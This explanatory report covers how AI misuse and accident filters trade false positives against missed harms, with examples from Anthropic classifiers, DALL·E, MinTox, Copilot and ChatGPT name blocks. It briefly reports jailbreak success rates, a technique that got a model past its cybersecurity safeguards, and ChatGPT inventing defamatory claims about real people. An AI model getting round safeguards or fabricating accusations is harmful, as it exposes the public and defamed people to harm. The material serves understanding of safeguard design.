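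The added passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts on answers and 10.9% of those on queries. Of the changed verdicts on queries, 72% went from correct to wrong. The researchers labelled a sample of 150 changed verdicts on answers by hand and found that 64% had gone from correct to wrong. Adding just one passage caused much of the effect.

The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts on 1,569 harmless queries from XSTest and OR-Bench, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. She and her colleagues suggest that harmless reference text pushes a guard towards "safe". This resembles raising the threshold, because the guard blocks fewer good queries and misses more bad ones, though its settings are unchanged. The resemblance is only partial, since some verdicts moved towards "unsafe".

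Kumar and colleagues found that an accident filter often needs the documents, so leaving them out to restore the original verdicts often isn't an option. An operator who supplies documents should therefore measure both error rates with them in place, and again when the retrieval system changes. However, She and colleagues found no easy way to prevent the changed verdicts. More reasoning by the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models cut its rate of changed verdicts on answers by about 1.5 percentage points. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes for several of them, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes on queries were for the worse.

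## How many legitimate requests do misuse filters block?

Misuse filters block anywhere from less than one in 1,000 legitimate requests to almost every legitimate request on a subject. The share depends largely on how much harm the developer fears and how precisely the filter can identify that harm. Anthropic's misuse filters have been near both extremes, and the company has published figures for several versions.

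### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025 to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules about which content to allow, such as recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many example requests and answers, and the company trains an input classifier and an output classifier on them. To reduce false positives, the company also trains the classifiers on harmless queries from a contractor.

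A prototype of Anthropic's misuse classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, but it refused too many harmless queries and used a lot of computing power. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement, an improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the share of real conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000, few enough to be due to chance. It also increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

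### Reading the question and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the request first and then keeps checking the answer as the model writes it. Seeing the request helps the filter catch disguised answers, and should also help it clear some innocent ones. For example, the lethal dose of a cleaning product is alarming by itself, but not in an answer to a question about keeping children safe.

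To compare the two designs fairly, the researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier less than half as often per attempt as in the other design. A serious weakness was an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The exchange classifier also refused about half as many requests on Anthropic's real traffic. Moving a threshold can't reduce both weaknesses and refusals, so the improvement came because the exchange classifier had more information.

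The exchange classifier used 50% more computing power than the pair it replaced, so in their final design Cunningham and colleagues first ran a linear probe, which uses much less. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges and sends them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses about 0.05% of all requests. This means only about one in 110 flagged exchanges ends in a refusal. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check that the user never notices.

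Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The researchers also trained the probe to disregard brief spikes by averaging its score over 16 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that one suspicious word could not block a whole answer. The training penalised the probe especially heavily for confidently flagging harmless text, because a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

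The table compares the four systems that the researchers tested.

| System | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Computing cost of the filter (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 8.8 | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

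Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research, describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The 87% is calculated from the 0.38% measured in 2025. That figure was an increase in refusals, measured on a different model, and the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero. The drop from the first version in the table is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, and its main advantages are its resistance to attack and its low compute use.

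The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that the filter scored but did not block. This block rate includes any correct refusals, so the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The rate is an average over all users, and it may be higher for scientists, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

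### Does judging the answer reduce needless refusals?

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that filters refuse too much mainly because they judge the request alone. Their work concerns models that accept images as well as text. These models often handle a harmful request safely on their own, by refusing or replying with a warning. A filter that reads only the request can't take the model's response into account, so it blocks the request anyway.

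Their filter, OutGuard, uses the model's internal signals to predict whether the answer will be harmful before the model has finished it. Li and Zhan sorted the training examples into four groups:

- harmless requests
- harmful requests that the model refused
- harmful requests that it answered with a warning or advice
- harmful requests that it answered harmfully

Only the last group counted as bad. The researchers trained a small classifier on each layer of the model and took a majority vote of those that did well on a validation set. They report that OutGuard was about as safe as existing filters and refused far less often, including on harmless XSTest prompts. They had added matching images to those prompts.

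Some of that reduction makes little difference to users, because when the model itself refuses a harmful request, they get a refusal with or without the filter. The gain on XSTest matters more, because users would otherwise have lost useful answers. Language models labelled the training examples, so OutGuard may have learned their mistakes.

The exchange classifier's results support part of the argument, since that filter judged answers as well as requests and refused less than its predecessor. But it still needed the request, and judging the answer doesn't help much when the same answer could serve a good or a bad purpose, as with the pyrotechnic charge.

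### Why false positives rose with Claude Fable 5

That problem became acute in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had offered to the public. The model's filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a filter fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

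Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. At the launch, it said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with dangerous research and its models had become better at real scientific work. As an example, it described a test in which the model had to predict how genetic changes would affect shell assembly in a simple virus used to deliver gene therapies. Without specific training for the task, the model did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

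Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, even though it knew that many of them were harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

According to the company's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier refusal rate of 0.05%, which counts requests rather than sessions. It is also weak evidence of how often the filter blocks biologists, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so a filter could block every biology question and still leave 95% of sessions unaffected.

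### The safety margin

Many of these false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin catches harmful requests that look almost harmless, which a filter with a higher threshold would miss. It also limits the damage from a partly successful attack. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a filter's boundary, so the attacker gains little if the requests blocked just inside that boundary are mostly harmless.

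The usual definition of a false positive includes every harmless request blocked in the margin, and Anthropic's August post on biology uses it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which appears to exclude these requests. Under that definition, a company could report fewer false positives while deliberately blocking just as many harmless requests.

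Anthropic broadened the filter further within weeks of the launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. By the time the controls ended on June 30, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

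Anthropic's tests suggest that this change prevented little harm. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and the company concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. Anthropic had an interest in playing the episode down, but if its account is right, programmers faced more false positives mainly because the government and the company needed to settle a dispute.

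### How Anthropic narrowed the filters

In August 2026 Anthropic reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It rewrote the classifier's constitution over several weeks to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The company expected far fewer fallbacks when people asked about lab results, symptoms or school biology, and said healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

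The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't establish an equal drop in false positives, since some of the requests that Fable 5 now answers may be ones the filter should stop. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate from before or after the change. Much of the improvement probably came from more accurate classification, because the old filter did so little to separate harmless biology from the rest.

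A new cybersecurity filter followed in September with Fable 5.1. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code should see about 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. The new filter also let people look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not develop ways to exploit them. The 60% figure doesn't show how often the filter still interrupts legitimate work. A cut of that size would leave 4% of a programmer's sessions wrongly flagged if the earlier rate was 10%, but only 0.4% if it was 1%.

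The current version, released in November, still has strong filters in both areas. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that need broader access can apply to use Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, through a verification programme for life sciences or cybersecurity.

### Who bears the cost

Misuse filters block legitimate requests mostly from biologists and security staff. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, says that neither model is recommended for professional biology research or drug development, and that people who do routine cybersecurity work should expect high rates of fallback to another model. The filters also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a document can trigger a fallback even if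 the user's question would not.

Some users also pay for blocked requests. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for biology requests that its filter stopped before the model had written anything. It did this to make coordinated attacks more expensive, and it did not charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at the same point. The company said that its false positive rates were lowest in the categories it charged for, but a biologist whose legitimate request falls within the filter's safety margin is still charged.

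Before the August update, the filters also affected patients, students and clinicians. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the filters had stopped some sessions mid-task over harmless requests and that the overblocking had become a running joke. One user complained that the model would not explain how babies are made.

Independent tests show that blocking affects some uses more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about attempts to evaluate Fable 5 in June, describes two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI. In one set, Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filter had blocked, and in the other, every blocked question counted as a failure.

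| Test | Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions | Blocked questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score hardly changed, but the science score fell by almost 38 points, moving the model from second place to 94th. That drop equals the share of science questions that the filter blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Since these are exam questions, nearly all the blocks were presumably false positives.

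Both columns match what real users experience. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus answers automatically, so someone asking this kind of question would usually still get a correct answer. Companies that use the model through the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

A weaker model is a poorer substitute on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents on long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of the tasks in which the filter had diverted work to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

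Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow a better comparison because they are the same model with different filters. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's analysis of Anthropic's published results, notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity filter, which had fired on tasks that did not involve cybersecurity.

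Verification shifts part of the burden of blocked requests from legitimate experts to those who can't or don't get approval. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to US companies and individuals in Anthropic's access programmes, which left out researchers elsewhere. Anthropic also uses "account trust signals" for its Opus 5 and 5.5 models to block fewer legitimate requests. Verification and trust signals both give the filter information that isn't in the text of a request. For example, a question about growing a virus is less likely to come from an attacker if a known vaccine laboratory sends it.

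### Why a more capable model may need a wider misuse filter

A model can do serious harm only if its help is good enough to use. A weak model that answers a question about designing viruses may give an attacker nothing more than a textbook would, so a developer has little reason to block the question. Once a model can do the work of an expert, answering the same question becomes dangerous. Misuse filters therefore have to cover more subjects as models become more capable.

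A better model also lowers the best threshold within each subject, which is *C* / (*C* + *H*), where *C* is the harm of a needless block and *H* is the harm of a missed bad output. If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the filter should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a better model makes *H* 100 times larger, the threshold falls to about 0.001%, and the filter blocks many more harmless requests. A fallback model that still gives blocked users a decent answer reduces *C*, which lowers the threshold further.

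Anthropic's choices fit this reasoning. It gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, citing the model's increased abilities. The filter on Fable 5.1 was also more likely to trigger than the one on Opus 5, a less capable model that the company offered at the same time. But these are one company's decisions, and they don't prove that the filter needed to be so wide.

A better classifier can offset the effect of a wider margin. Fable 5.1 had a wider margin than Fable 5 but fewer false positives at launch, at least by Anthropic's narrower definition. A classifier that separated harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly would block no legitimate requests, however high the stakes. Anthropic hasn't built one for biology, where whether a request is harmful often depends on why the person is asking.

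Blocking a request also prevents only the harm the model would add beyond other sources, which is little if weaker models and public tools can already give the same help. A filter that was reasonable when a model was far ahead of the alternatives could therefore become too broad as other models catch up.

How much a safeguard blocks also depends on whether users can see it. Fable 5 initially had a further safeguard that acted without telling users. In a June 2026 statement quoted on the blog of software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. The company called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the fallbacks visible.

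## How do filters catch harmful content that nobody asked for?

A harmless request can lead to a nude picture, an insult in a translation, copied code or a false claim about a real person. Developers have handled each of these accidents differently, with some filters using a fixed list of forbidden words or names and others using a trained classifier.

### Sexual and violent images

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an early version of an image generator that sometimes sexualised people in response to innocent prompts. One prompt asked for a person enjoying a picnic in a park, and another for a woman with her mouth open in shock. The problem was most noticeable in images of women. The early version also occasionally drew public figures whom the user had not named.

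OpenAI trained a classifier to check every finished image for nudity and sexual content. The company first labelled the training images by whether a text filter had flagged the prompt, but many of these labels were wrong because a flagged prompt could still produce a harmless image. It then checked 1,024 of the images by hand to choose a cut-off, and relabelled the training images with Microsoft's image-recognition service. Better training settings and cleaner labels together cut the false positive rate on one test from 22.3% to about 10%, while recall stayed at about 88%.

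The classifier also tended to miss images in which only a small area was sexual. OpenAI made extra training examples by pasting a sexual image over a fifth of a harmless one. It pasted harmless patches into other images too, so that the classifier would not learn to flag every image with a pasted patch. On 64 difficult images, this raised recall from 48% to 64%. Checking three sections of each image, instead of only the centre, raised it to 78%.

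When the classifier flags an image, the system runs the prompt again. DALL·E 3 makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, and on the second attempt the classifier's score steers those steps away from sexual content. If the classifier flagged a harmless image by mistake, the user may simply get a different picture. With this method, 0.7% of prompts chosen to provoke unrequested sexual images still produced them, but OpenAI gave no figure for the early version.

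*ART* (2024), a study of image generators and harmless prompts, gives a rough idea of how often ordinary users might see such images without a filter. The researchers ran 248 everyday photo captions through Stable Diffusion 1.5, a freely available model, and made five images from each. For 16 of the captions (6.5%), at least one of six detectors flagged an image. The detectors raised 24 flags in all, so they flagged between 16 and 24 of the 1,240 images, or 1.3% to 1.9%. Some of these were probably false alarms, since the researchers attributed the result mainly to the detectors' sensitivity.

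The same researchers built a program that rewrites prompts until they look harmless but produce harmful images. Depending on the version of Stable Diffusion, 56% to 63% of the prompts it wrote passed as safe and led to a flagged image within five tries. Someone who searches for innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful images can therefore find them easily, but this doesn't show how often users type them by chance.

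Image models and their filters have changed since then. OpenAI now uses a reasoning model, trained on its content policies, to judge finished images and videos. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), on OpenAI's video generator, reports how much unsafe output the filters blocked and how much harmless output they allowed.

| Category | Unsafe output blocked | Harmless output allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sex, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
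| Nudity or sex, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

The false positive rates run from 0.9% to 5.4%. The self-harm filter has both the highest recall and the highest false positive rate, so OpenAI may have given it a stricter threshold. The test prompts came from red-teamers, so the harmless videos were probably harder to judge than ordinary ones. But if 1.5% of ordinary videos were violent by accident, only about a third of the violence filter's blocks would be correct even at a 3% false positive rate.

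OpenAI's more recent image reports cover only one side of this trade-off. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test that used prompts written to produce forbidden images, in which 22% of the pictures broke OpenAI's rules. A check on the finished image caught 87.3% of those, a check on the prompt caught 77.2%, and the two together caught 96.1%. When the model reasoned before drawing, 6.7% of its images broke the rules. The prompt check caught 47.8% of these, and the image check caught 76.9%. The image check matters far more for accidents, because the prompt is harmless.

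In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reported that 1.09% of such prompts led to an unsafe image reaching the user with one new model and 1.41% with another, compared with 1.64% for version 2.0. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Neither report gives a false positive rate, so we can't tell whether legitimate users are now blocked more or less often. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that the filter rejected finished images as sexual when ChatGPT would produce them, though one complaint is little evidence of how often this happens.

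### Insults added in translation

Translation systems sometimes turn a neutral sentence into an insult, often because they don't know a rare word. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, give the example of a woman who describes herself as "a stocky girl". Meta's SeamlessM4T system translated this into Spanish as "una chica estúpida", a stupid girl. The researchers, who work at Meta, built a filter called MinTox that works as follows:

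1. The system translates the sentence as usual.
2. MinTox checks the translation against a list of toxic words in that language. If it finds none, the user gets the translation.
3. If it finds one, it checks the original sentence against a list for the original language. If the original also contains a toxic word, the translation stands, because a faithful translation of an insult should be insulting.
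4. If the original is clean, the system translates the sentence again with the detected word banned.

The ban works because a translation system builds several candidate translations at once, a piece at a time. MinTox drops any candidate that contains the banned word and keeps the others. In the example, the second attempt produced "una chica robusta", which is correct.

Costa-jussà and colleagues tested MinTox on an older Meta model across many languages. On a general set of sentences, the share of translations with an added toxic word fell from 0.592% to 0.033%. BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, fell slightly from 17.96 to 17.29, while a second quality measure hardly changed. MinTox was much less effective on speech output, where it removed about a quarter to a half of the added toxicity. It bans words only in the text, so the later steps that turn text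 into sound can still introduce a toxic word. The speech recogniser used for scoring may also have transcribed some words incorrectly.

A Spanish speaker then read 856 translations that the word list had flagged and found that 826 were insulting. That 96.5% precision is very high for a rare error, but the test sentences all described people by traits such as age, build or disability, which gave the system many opportunities to produce insults. The 30 false positives included the word "vegas". MinTox retranslates the text instead of refusing, so the user still gets a translation, though perhaps a worse one.

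After the second translation, 76 of the 856 sentences still contained an insult, and the word list missed 17 of those. Sixteen of the 17 contained "burro" (donkey), which was not on the list. The filter can therefore replace an insult it detects with one it doesn't. The speaker read only flagged translations, so the test didn't measure how many insults the list missed from the start.

Some banned words also came back, because the system assembles words from fragments and MinTox banned only the combination of fragments it had seen. The Catalan word "porqueria", meaning filth, survived 17 times because the system built it from other fragments. Banning every word on the list removed more toxicity, but took more computing power and lowered translation quality a little.

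A filter can remove an insult without fixing the mistranslation that caused it. SeamlessM4T translated "a hearing-impaired girl" into Catalan with a vulgar insult. The second attempt removed the insult but produced "una noia de l'herring", roughly "a girl of the herring". Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that better translation of rare words would reduce added insults without any filter. If so, the 2023 rates may overstate the problem in current systems. Meta kept MinTox in its next translation system, described in *Seamless* (2023), and also removed training examples in which only one of the two languages contained a toxic word.

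### Copied text and code

Language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes repeat them in response to ordinary requests. A user who thinks the text is original may then publish someone else's work without credit or permission.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 harmless writing tasks, such as letters, essays and tutorials, and searched ten terabytes of web text for matches to the output. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the output was in passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Text that people wrote for similar tasks usually had no such overlap, except for some film reviews that were plainly plagiarised.

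A filter that blocked every 50-character match would block too much, because many of these matches are stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Requiring a longer match would block far fewer outputs. Nearly all the outputs contained a match of 30 characters, about 2.5% contained one of 100, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest matches are hard to explain by chance. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server.

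Asking the model not to copy helps only partly. This cut the average overlap for Meta's Llama models from about 16% to about 6%, but the models tested still sometimes reproduced passages of 600 to 700 characters. Aerni and colleagues conclude that preventing the worst cases takes stronger measures. They noticed signs of existing filters, including a "RECITATION" error from Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI answers that stopped mid-sentence. All of these models are now obsolete, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

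Code is particularly prone to copying, and GitHub has for years filtered copied code from the suggestions of Copilot, its coding assistant. Before releasing the filter, GitHub (2021) studied 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to nearly 300 employees. A program flagged 473 suggestions that shared a stretch of at least 60 words and symbols, roughly six lines, with the training data. After removing near-duplicates, a researcher checked the remaining 185 by hand and judged that 41 were really copied, about one for every ten weeks that an employee used the tool. The rest were mostly things any programmer might write, such as lists of prime numbers or the standard way to use a popular software package.

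Counting repeats, only about 17% of the flagged suggestions were recitations. The false positive rate was still below 0.1%, because the program flagged very few of the suggestions it checked. GitHub's researcher did not search the unflagged suggestions for missed recitations, and noted that some copies with an obvious source were hard for the program to detect.

The Copilot filter that developers received in June 2022 could block suggestions that matched public code for 150 characters or more, not counting spaces. Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it with an index of all public code on GitHub. According to GitHub's settings guide, block mode hides suggestions that match or nearly match. The index leaves out private code and code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub updates it only every few months, so the filter will miss copies of any code that isn't in the index.

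According to GitHub (2023), fewer than 1% of suggestions match public code, but matches are far more common in empty or nearly empty files, where the model has little to adapt to. Matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of projects, which suggests that much of it is common property in practice. GitHub's example is FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that prints numbers and replaces some with words. A GitHub help page tells users to test the match detector by asking for FizzBuzz, because the usual solution is almost certain to match.

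Blocking such code protects almost nobody and can stop routine work. In *Disabled “Suggestions Matching Public Code”*, a page of tips for organisations that block matches, the developer samqbush advises against asking Copilot for a complete "pom.xml", a standard settings file for Java projects, and recommends asking for it without two of its main sections and adding those afterwards. This takes more work and produces much the same file.

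GitHub acknowledged in *Preview* (2022) that blocking didn't suit every use. Since 2023 it has let users choose to see matching suggestions with links to the original code and its licence. Its newer coding agent, which works through a task on its own, doesn't support blocking. It only marks matches in its log, even when an organisation has chosen to block them, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). A company that relies on blocking to avoid licence disputes therefore has to read the agent's logs.

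### False claims about real people

In 2023 ChatGPT generated false, damaging stories about several people. One was about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, who threatened to sue for defamation. Another was a false accusation of sexual harassment against Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, based on an article that didn't exist.

OpenAI's response became widely known in late 2024, when users found that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the chat ended if the name appeared anywhere in the prompt, and that the names of Turley and another law professor, Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists three more, including Hood's, which had been stopping the chatbot since about a month after his threat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know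 why* (2024) attributes the behaviour to a filter with the names written into it. Willison noted that developers could still get the names from OpenAI's models through the API, so the filter was probably separate from the model.

This filter prevents false statements about Hood by blocking all statements that name him. ChatGPT could not discuss his work as mayor or summarise a news report that mentioned him. The block also affected anyone who shared a listed name. A job applicant called David Faber, for instance, could not have used ChatGPT to improve a CV with his name on it. The AI Incident Database, which records harm from AI systems, mentions this problem and adds that the block could be abused. For example, somebody might put a listed name in a document to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

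At least one name was on the list by mistake. OpenAI told reporters that a tool had wrongly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection, according to Deccan Herald, and the company fixed this within days. The other names still stopped the chatbot then. In April 2025, Turley said that ChatGPT was suppressing him and several others, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group. His list included Mayer, whose name OpenAI had already unblocked, so the list is weak evidence of which names were still blocked.

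The list also didn't protect anyone who wasn't on it. ChatGPT could invent the same kind of story about another mayor, and OpenAI couldn't add that mayor's name until it learned of the story.

### A public service's choice

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, and people mostly use it for help with things such as taxes and permits. In *Output guardrails* (July 2024), the chatbot's developers explain that they added a filter because testers who tried to provoke bad answers had found several problems that they did not think they could fix by rewriting its instructions.

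The team considered three designs. Several separate checks by a language model would show which rule an answer had broken, but would be slow and expensive. A specially trained model might be more accurate, but would need a large set of examples and retraining. The team chose a single check, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the finished answer and applies all the rules at once. This took less time and computing power than separate checks, and the team reported good accuracy in tests, though the record includes no figures. If an answer fails, the user sees a general message that doesn't identify the broken rule.

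The developers worried more about false positives than about missed errors. They wrote that false positives would make the service less useful by "constricting functionality", while some missed errors were acceptable in a closed pilot. Limiting the pilot to a small group of invited users kept *H*, the harm of a missed error in the cost formula, fairly low. The same reasoning may not apply to a public launch, where a bad answer could reach far more people.

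### Fixed lists and trained classifiers

Because a list is predictable, OpenAI could be confident that ChatGPT would not print "Brian Hood", and could see exactly why a conversation had stopped. A list can also be fast enough to check suggestions as a programmer types. GitHub allows 10 to 20 milliseconds to search billions of files.

Lists are weak because they treat every use of an item alike. Adding "burro" to MinTox's list would catch the 16 insults it missed, but would also flag accurate translations about donkeys. MinTox limits the damage from such false positives by checking the original sentence and offering another translation. A block on a name does neither, so when it makes the same kind of error, the user loses the whole answer.

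A trained classifier can consider context. Images need something of this kind because a list of words can't describe every picture that a harmless prompt might produce. But a classifier can fail unpredictably, as DALL·E 3's did when only part of an image was sexual. It also learns any mistakes in its training labels. *ART* adds that people from different cultures disagree about which images are harmful, so detectors trained in North America and Asia don't always classify an image the same way.

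A language model that follows written rules falls between the two, because its operator can change what it blocks by editing the rules, much as with a list, and it can still consider context. GOV.UK Chat's filter works this way. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model designed to apply written rules, but *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better. The model can also be slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI first uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its own similar system should check.

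The best choice depends largely on how often the listed item is harmless. A list works well for a slur that a translation adds to the original, because there is seldom a good reason for it, but badly for a person's name, because most sentences that contain the name are acceptable. A classifier could instead block sentences that accuse a named person of wrongdoing, which would let ChatGPT describe Hood's work as mayor. But it would also block true reports of crimes unless it could check the accusation against a reliable source.

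## Can a filter catch factual mistakes?

Filters generally have more trouble with factual mistakes than with harmful content. A classifier can learn from examples what nudity or insults look like, but a false sentence usually looks just like a true one. For example, the cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. An answer that names KRAS G12D instead is wrong by one letter, and nothing in its wording or tone reveals the error.

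Researchers call factual mistakes hallucinations, a term that also covers statements that a supplied document doesn't support. To catch a factual mistake, a filter needs either the right answer or some sign that the model was guessing. A filter that is a language model was trained on much of the same text as the model it checks, so it may lack the right answer too. Developers can give the filter documents to check against, compare several answers to the same question, or delete the claims most likely to be wrong.

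### Checking each claim against documents

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, and a filter can use the same documents. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested filters that work as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that can each be true or false.
2. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, scores each claim against the documents.
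3. The filter removes claims that score below a threshold.
4. A language model joins the remaining claims into a new answer.

The entailment model can check a claim against the whole document at once or against each sentence separately. In the strictest sentence-by-sentence version, a claim passes only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it. This rule can reject true claims that depend on two sentences together. If one sentence gives a scientist's birth year as 1950 and another gives the year she won a prize as 1990, neither alone supports the claim that she won it at about 40.

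Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models matched or beat language models that rated each claim, while using less than a hundredth of the computing power.

The method tests whether the documents support a claim, not whether the claim is true. If a document is out of date, the filter will pass an outdated claim and block the correct one. It will also block true claims that the documents don't mention. That may suit a company whose chatbot should answer only from the company's manuals, but in a general chatbot these blocks are false positives.

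A general chatbot often has no documents to check its answer against, so the filter has to search for evidence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which may need several searches and calls to a language model. This process is too slow and expensive to run while the model writes its answer.

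### Measuring whether several answers agree

A filter can look for signs of guessing without any documents. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus on errors that are arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with the random choices a model makes as it writes. A model that sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D is making this kind of error. Their method has three steps:

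1. The model answers the same question several times, ten in the main experiments.
2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. The filter works out the probability *p* of each group and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the answers are more spread out.

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

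The sum runs over all the groups. If the model's own probabilities aren't available, using the share of answers in each group works about as well.

The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. When Meta's Llama 2 was asked what the protein STARD10 does, its answers described three unrelated functions. Three equally likely groups give an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10, and the method correctly flagged the answer. The model gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service as "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The grouping step treated these as different answers, which gives an entropy of about 0.64, so the method wrongly flagged a correct answer.

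Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which also counts differences in wording as uncertainty. Neither measure can detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model always repeats a common misconception, for example, its semantic entropy is zero.

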